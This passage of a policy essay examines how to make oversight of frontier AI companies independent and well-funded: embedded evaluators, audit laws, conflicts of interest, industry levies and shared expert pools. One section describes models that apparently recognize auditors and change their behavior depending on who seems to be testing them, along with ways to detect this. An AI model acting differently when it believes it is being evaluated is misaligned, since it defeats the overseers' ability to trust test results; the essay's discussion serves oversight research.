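Access did not remove the uncertainty. In a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR estimated that scores on the company's main index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what they are taking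 on trust.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's team had been working at Anthropic for a month when the company's chief executive proposed the embedded evaluators described earlier. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and that outsiders would have to verify that they were doing so. The evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's, and would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

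Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access whether or not its competitors did the same. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that evaluators would be able to publish without the company's editorial control. The redactions in November did not strictly break the promise of editorial independence, because METR could still state its main conclusions, but readers did not get most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

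Six days after Amodei's essay, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter setting out conditions for such arrangements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) came from a network of evaluation groups, and the signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter has five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent of the company and has full editorial control. It has no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on its findings.
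2. The company brings in several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects a short list of interests such as security and privacy. They can also speak directly to the board.
4. The company cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator has reason to expect that its funding will continue.
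5. The evaluator has the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. On November 16 the company announced pilots with four evaluators, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes many of the terms, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not keep Altman's promise.

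The table compares two of these pilots with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, talks with researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
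| Company's control over publication | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

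The ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes further than the letter would allow, and it covers the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will see them. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access.

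Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks by its staff. But asking an employee who knows about a problem is often the quickest way to find it, and the rule lets OpenAI keep that employee's account out of the report if Apollo cannot establish it independently.

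METR's pilot at OpenAI gives the evaluator more freedom in a narrower area. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and will set the priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its specialists will analyze the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

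All the pilots at OpenAI are a first phase. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison stay longer than six weeks, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

### The White House accord and state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for their commitments to the U.S. government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these commitments. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent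 board committee that reviews compliance.

The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no audit a year later.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and still meet the same commitment as a company that commissioned a thorough audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the word "auditor" guarantees little without them.

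Some states have started to fill these gaps. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois now requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish. California is creating a registry of AI auditors and will prohibit anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. A second California law calls for a state agency to organize working groups to set standards. Virginia has told a commission to recommend how the state could license auditors. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

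Of these laws, Illinois's is the strongest for an outside auditor, because a developer cannot simply choose to end the arrangement. The California registry addresses Desai's complaint, but its value will depend on how hard it is to join. As the coalition describes them, neither approach requires a developer to get the auditor's approval before releasing a model, so a critical audit would have its effect mainly through publicity and any other action officials chose to take.

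In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would cover both auditing and embedded evaluators.

### Objections to the evaluators

Lilian Edwards's warning about cultural capture, described earlier, concerns what happens to evaluators after they start working inside a company. Others think the leading evaluators were too close to the companies from the start. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that many METR staff might fail that test. He also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take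 away any authority it has.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar complaints and some replies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR also points out that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. People in the field add that the field has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

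The last reply has some merit. A rule that excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at an AI company would protect independence, but it would also exclude many of the people who know what to look for. Under the detection model, auditors would be less likely to find a flaw, though more likely to report one they found. Accounting can have strict independence rules because there are plenty of accountants to choose from.

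Refusing AI companies' money is not enough to make an evaluator independent, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traces the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum's members and finds that billionaires who invested in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an environmental group with the same links to BP and Shell. He anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares, but replies that public trust depends on the structure of these ties, whatever the individuals intend.

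These links could give evaluators a motive to go easy on the companies, but they don't show that anyone has done so. METR's published reviews include findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, though this is only partly reassuring because outsiders can't count the findings an evaluator decided not to pursue. Evaluators could also be biased toward alarming results, which some donors might welcome. Many of the donors belong to or sympathize with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider AI a threat to humanity.

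A more specific worry is that evaluators want companies to invite them back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot prevent a company from using future access to influence evaluators. He adds that its check on evaluators' employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. OpenAI's rules for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may address some of these problems.

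Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce must therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers similarly depended on the judges who gave them cases. Transluce has promised to publish a list of the requests OpenAI refuses, which makes the pressure this dependence creates easier to notice. Only a right to return, which a law could provide, would remove that pressure.

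Among the objections, the two sides are closest on redaction. Even the evaluators' open letter accepts that companies have some legitimate secrets. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting is that the details could help other developers speed up, which people worried about a race should take seriously. The two sides mainly disagree about who should decide what to redact. Anthropic made that decision for METR's assessment. A neutral party with access to the full text could judge whether each redaction was necessary, as courts sometimes do with confidential documents.

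### Models that recognize the auditor

Even a fully independent team with access to every file would have to deal with a model that can adapt to whoever is testing it. Transluce's August 2026 experiment, described earlier, found such adaptation by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the user's apparent identity. Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not "really know how to solve it."

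To check whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking, auditors can run each test several times, posing as a lab employee in one run, an ordinary customer in another, and so on. Differences between the answers show roughly how much the apparent identity matters. Even if the answers are the same, the model may have noticed that every version was a test.

The auditor can also read records of what the model did before the audit began. Transluce will have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs at OpenAI, and METR will have monitoring records from the reinforcement learning run it examines. The model could not have adapted its behavior in those records to the auditor, although it may have recognized OpenAI's own tests. An outsider with ordinary access could vary the identities but would never see the records. With enough records to read, even an auditor with full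 access would soon need more staff.

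## Whether public funding and shared expert pools would close the gap

An overseer with too few people could get help from public funding or from a shared pool of experts that many overseers pay for together. Either remedy has to provide enough money and the right skills, leave the overseer independent of whoever supplies them, and last. Criminal defense systems have tried both and have had particular trouble making them last.

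### A right without a budget

*Gideon* required states to provide lawyers but set no standard for how much time a lawyer should have for each case. Guidelines from 1973 implied an average of 13.9 hours for a felony and 5.2 hours for a misdemeanor, according to ABA Journal. The National Public Defense Workload Study, published in 2023, recommends 35 hours for even a low-level felony. A lawyer working 2,080 hours a year could handle about 150 felonies at the old figure and 59 at the new one, so an office would need two and a half times as many lawyers for the same cases.

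The new figures are experienced defense lawyers' judgments of how long competent work takes. They don't show that a lawyer with 35 hours catches more mistakes than one with 25. But the study found that many public defenders had too much work even by the 1973 guidelines.

Public funding can disappear quickly, as it did in the U.S. federal courts in 2025. More than 90% of federal criminal defendants have court-appointed lawyers, and private panel lawyers handle about 40% of these cases. On July 3, the money to pay the panel lawyers ran out. U.S. Courts' *Funding Crisis Leaves Defense Lawyers Working Without Pay* (2025) attributes the shortfall to a law from that March, which froze the courts' funding at the previous year's level. Defendants still had a right to a lawyer, so judges kept appointing lawyers whom the courts couldn't pay.

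The courts hoped to resume payments to CJA panel attorneys on October 1, but the government shut down that day. Payments resumed in mid-November, when about $98 million in bills was unpaid (Boleman, 2026, *CJA panel attorneys to receive full compensation after payment lapse*).

Most panel lawyers in Virginia seem to have stayed, though several long-serving ones resigned in North Dakota. The funding shortage may have hurt error detection more by deterring investigators and expert witnesses, who also went unpaid. Boleman reports that some contractors in western Virginia turned down cases because they feared being paid late or not at all. A lawyer without an investigator or an expert can still negotiate a plea but will find it hard to check the state's evidence.

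Congress then gave the program $1.766 billion for 2026, an increase of 21.7%. About $70 million of this was for the previous year's unpaid bills, according to the figures in U.S. Courts' *Defender Services*. For 2025, Congress had approved $129 million less than the courts requested, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Funding Shortfall for Criminal Justice Act Could Impact Quality and Availability* (2025). Earlier budget crises had also interrupted payments to panel lawyers, though U.S. Courts notes that the interruptions rarely exceeded a few weeks in a year.

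A public defense budget can also become inadequate without anyone cutting it, because prosecutors decide how much work the defense has. Federal defender offices give harder cases more weight when they measure workload, and their weighted workload from capital prosecutions tripled from 1,070 in 2023 to 3,293 in 2025. U.S. Courts projects 4,600 for 2026. An AI auditor on a fixed budget would have the same problem if developers started releasing models more often.

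On December 1, 2026, the Los Angeles County Public Defender, the country's largest public defense agency, announced that it would turn away potentially hundreds of people charged with minor crimes in Long Beach over the next three months. *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases* (Chien, 2026) describes a staffing crisis that has lasted for years. California is one of only two states that provide no money for the basic defense of poor people (Rubin, 2026, *New commission takes aim at California’s broken public defense system*), so its counties pay for it.

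An overloaded public defender's office that turns people away may protect the clients it already has. It also puts pressure on the county, because the court generally can't jail someone who was denied a lawyer. An overloaded AI auditor could refuse work too, but this would put no pressure on anyone if the developer could release its model without an audit.

In Oregon, more than 4,000 defendants had no lawyer in April 2025. In September 2026, the governor said the number waiting had fallen by 66% in a year (Merison, 2026, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*). Three months later, the state's auditors found that the commission in charge couldn't tell whether the lawyers it hired were doing the work they billed for, or how well (OPB, 2026, *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says*). The drop is real progress for people who had no lawyer. But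 a funder that can count lawyers and can't judge their work will be tempted to hire as many as possible at the lowest price. Funders of AI audits could make the same mistake if they count audits without judging their quality.

### Who would pay for AI oversight

The simplest way to fund AI oversight publicly is to expand the government institutes that already test models. They don't need the companies' money, but they answer to politicians. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that officials at the U.S. government's center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House's accord with the leading AI companies gives it a stake in how well those companies appear to be doing, although the reported request doesn't show that anyone changed a finding.

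A levy would make the companies pay for oversight instead of taxpayers. The closest existing model is the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and disciplines them. Public companies and broker-dealers have to pay the fee, which was set at a total of $306 million for 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a U.S. Commerce Department study of AI accountability, lists similar boards for AI auditors among its ideas.

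The companies that pay the fee can't cut it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can, because it approves the PCAOB's budget and fee every year. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had objected to the board's salaries as far back as 2007. In December 2025, the PCAOB cut its budget by 9.4% and its chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has set its 2027 budget at $350 million, about 12% less than in 2025. The SEC still has to approve it, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). Automatic federal spending cuts also apply to the PCAOB, even though industry supplies the money. They forced it to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026).

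These cuts may have done little harm. The PCAOB had underspent its budget by more than 7% a year on average since 2018, and one departing board member wanted a deeper cut. Still, an industry fee is exposed to politics if officials set the amount every year. A law could instead set an AI levy at a fixed percentage of each developer's spending on computing. Funding would then grow with the companies, without annual approval. Congress could still repeal the levy, but only by passing a new law.

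The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with a larger role than the PCAOB's. The clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, oversee their firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. The proposal relies on private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so it could face some of the same political pressure.

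Neutral assignment is the best part of this plan. Public companies choose the firms that audit their accounts, so those firms have a reason to please them. An auditor working through the clearinghouse could criticize one company without losing its next assignment. If the clearinghouse assigned audits at random, researchers could also learn which auditors find more problems in similar systems, much as they used Philadelphia's log book to compare defense lawyers. With so few leading developers, though, collecting enough audits might take years.

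The opt-in fee is harder to defend because developers could stay out if they expected a bad result or leave after getting one. Companies might join anyway if customers or insurers insisted on accredited audits, but few of them seem to insist yet. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, by Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, reports that industry demand is still too weak and that venture capitalists hesitate to invest in the market.

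| | Who pays | Whether a company can refuse to pay | Who chooses the auditor | Who can reduce the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Not applicable | The institute does the testing itself | Legislature |
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers | No | The company under audit | SEC |
| Proposed clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | Yes | The clearinghouse | Companies, by staying out |
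| Fixed percentage levy | All large AI developers | No | Depends on the law | Legislature, by changing the law |

Companies that pay for oversight may also want a say in what counts as safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes separating the writing of safety standards from testing, and funding the standards entirely from outside the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund for assessors, run by an independent nonprofit. Industry, academics and nonprofits would all help write the requirements for assessors. Companies know things that would improve those requirements, but they would also be helping to decide who may examine them. A compulsory levy could pay for testing, so that no company could withhold its share, and general taxes could pay for the standards.

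### What a small levy would buy

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $17.9 billion. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, and it expected to have 817 staff at the end of the year, or about $443,000 per person, including rent, travel and computer systems. The table shows how many people a levy on Anthropic alone could support at that cost.

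| Levy on computing and infrastructure | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.8 million | 4 |
| 0.1% | $17.9 million | 40 |
| 1% | $179 million | 404 |

A 0.1% levy would pay for more people than METR employed in April 2026. If all 40 people worked only on assessments the size of METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, they could complete about 75 a year. A 2% levy would raise as much as the PCAOB's 2027 budget, and the rate could be lower if other developers paid too.

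AI researchers may cost much more than accountants. At $1 million each, the 0.1% levy would support about 18 people, and the auditors would also need computing power. Anthropic would still spend a thousand times as much on computing as its overseers spent on everything, but this ratio wouldn't matter much unless the company used its money to make checking harder. Even a very small levy would pay for far more checks than overseers can afford now.

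A percentage levy would also be easier on small developers than a fixed charge for each audit. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for smaller firms, they will go without it and leave gaps in the market.

Finding 40 suitable people would be harder than finding the money. AI companies can pay very high salaries, and a government pay scale could rule out many of the best candidates. The law that created the PCAOB avoids this problem by allowing it to pay salaries comparable to the private sector's. PCAOB member Kara Stein called this "an essential policy tool," although the recent pay cuts show that the law doesn't guarantee such salaries.

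The new staff would also need different kinds of skill. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people might attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's internal controls and weigh the evidence for them. Neither group can assess everything. Some of the necessary methods don't exist yet, though a levy could fund research to develop them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

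### Sharing specialists

Overseers can share experts when there are too few for each to hire its own. Suppose 20 audit teams each need a specialist in chip security for two weeks a year. One full-time employee could cover all 40 weeks, and at $443,000 a year each team would pay about $22,000. This would work badly if several developers released models in the same month and all the teams needed the specialist at once.

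American death penalty cases provide the best-known example of such a pool, and of how one can end. The constitutional right to a lawyer doesn't cover the later appeals in which prisoners on death row challenge their convictions and sentences. In 1988, Congress created a network of resource centers at the urging of federal judges, who worried that many of these prisoners had inadequate lawyers. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Cause That's Lost Its Appeal*, the centers' lawyers represented some prisoners themselves and recruited and advised other lawyers. Private lawyers new to these cases could get guidance and materials from specialists. The 20 centers received $19 million in a year, according to NACDL, an average of less than $1 million each.

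In 1995 Congress voted to end the funding, and the federal money ran out the following year. Opponents said the centers needlessly delayed justice, according to Prison Legal News' *State Murder Machine Picks Up Speed*. Any effective overseer can expect a similar complaint, because finding and correcting problems takes time. Someone who is confident that the convictions are sound, or that the models are safe, will see this time as wasted.

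Charity was unlikely to replace the lost money. Sister Helen Prejean, who works with prisoners on death row, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors think of starving children and many other causes first. AI evaluators currently have generous donors, but a change in donors' priorities could affect most evaluators at once.

The number of executions can't show how many errors the centers caught. Executions rose from 14 in 1991 to 56 in 1995, before the federal money ran out. Cases also take so many years that a change in one year may reflect much earlier decisions. A better test would compare how often courts overturned death sentences for prisoners with and without a center's help, though even this would be misleading if the centers chose the strongest cases or the most desperate ones.

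Stronger evidence for pooling comes from public defender's offices, which pool lawyers, investigators and other specialists. Studies of the offices in Philadelphia and San Francisco found that they got better results than appointed lawyers did, and Philadelphia's office could hire experts without asking a judge. But neither study separates the effect of shared experts from that of the office's other resources, or measures how many mistakes the experts found.

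Some of the resource centers' work continues inside the regular federal defense system. Federal defender offices advise private panel lawyers on technical subjects and death penalty cases. Judiciary policy encourages creating specialist units for death penalty appeals, according to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 6, § 655 Establishment of Capital Habeas Units and Other Resources*. The Defender Services Office, which administers the federal program, pays for national training events that two groups of specialist contractors plan.

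The program pays "coordinating discovery attorneys" to help defense teams organize and search huge collections of digital evidence in complicated cases. This is close to what a group of AI auditors would need. But the 2025 funding freeze left no money for another such contract, according to U.S. Courts' *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Summary*. The frozen budget could pay for the defender offices' existing staff but not for important improvements in training. A pool inside a larger organization may be harder to abolish than 20 separate centers, but it can still be left short of money when the organization has to pay its own staff first.

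AI overseers could share several things besides specialists:

- **Staff on loan.** AI companies could lend researchers to an audit pool for a year. This would bring in people who know how the newest systems work, but they would expect to return to their employers. They shouldn't audit their own company, and a rival might refuse to show them its secrets. Loans from universities, or between government institutes, would avoid some of these conflicts but provide less recent experience.
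- **Computing power.** A common computing cluster would let small teams repeat tests many times and study models whose weights are public. It would help less with a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the auditor would still need the developer's permission.
- **Tests and tools.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. standards agency, has started a voluntary program that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. NIST warned that the first version has few datasets and tasks, so a good score may not predict how a model performs elsewhere, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains.

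Shared tools are probably the easiest of these to start with, because they don't require anyone to change jobs and another team can use them at little extra cost. But a test becomes less reliable the more often auditors use it, because developers, or the models themselves, are more likely to learn to recognize it.

### AI assistants for the overseer

An AI assistant could reduce the need for scarce experts by reading all the material and telling them where to look. In the earlier model, an expert who could check only 20 of 1,000 places had a 9.5% chance of finding at least one of five flaws. Suppose the assistant reads all 1,000 places and marks 54 as suspicious, including four of the five with flaws. If the expert picks 20 times at random from the marked places, the chance of finding at least one flaw rises to about 79%. The assistant can be wrong about most of the places it marks and still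 be very useful, provided the expert can tell which warnings are real.

The assistant can be less capable overall than the system it helps examine. Transluce trained a small specialized model, based on Llama-8B, to describe what activates individual parts of a neural network. The model did this better than GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. Transluce had plenty of training data because it could score descriptions automatically, by checking how well they predicted the network's activity. This approach works best where problems are hard to find but easy to confirm. It would help less with questions such as whether a company's safety culture is good enough.

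An overseer may also have to get its assistant from the company it oversees. METR used Anthropic's own models to analyze much of the data in its study of Anthropic. A model may miss the same things as a closely related model because the two learned from similar data and feedback, though this doesn't mean METR's results were wrong. If the assistant in the example misses all five flaws, following its advice is worse than choosing at random, as it is with a disclosure list that omits them.

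The overseer can measure part of this problem by planting errors in the material and counting how many the assistant finds. An assistant that misses half of them needs close supervision. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the assistant would catch unfamiliar kinds of failure. Using a second assistant from a different developer would help if the two make different mistakes. The expert should also check some places that neither assistant marked.

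People may not make unaided checks once they have a convincing assistant. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in an AI system's wrong answers after doing their own research, and one AI judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments checked less when it had a critic. An audit plan could therefore set the number of unaided checks before anyone sees the assistant's report.

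### When every overseer makes the same mistake

A shared pool can spread errors as well as expertise. Several prosecution analysts halved blood-type statistics for the same mistaken reason, and a defense pool that taught its lawyers the wrong rule could do as much harm. If all AI auditors learned from the same few people and used the same tests, a weakness in those tests could cause them to miss the same flaw at every company.

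Two overseers who work separately can estimate how many problems they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 problems in a system and the other finds 10 in the same system, with six on both lists. The second overseer found half of the first one's 12 problems. If it finds about half of all problems, then its own 10 imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different problems between them, so about four remain unfound. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations.

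The calculation assumes that a problem one overseer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Shared training breaks this assumption. If both overseers came from one pool and used the same tools, the first might also have found all 10 of the second one's problems. The formula would then give a total of 12, which would mean they had found everything, even if there were 20. Agreement between members of one pool is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

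Two pools with different methods, tools and funding sources would reduce this risk, but they would also divide a small number of experts and lose some of the savings that made sharing attractive. Sending both pools to every audit would roughly double the cost. Sending both to a randomly chosen tenth of audits would add only about 10% and, after enough audits, would still show how often one pool catches what the other misses.
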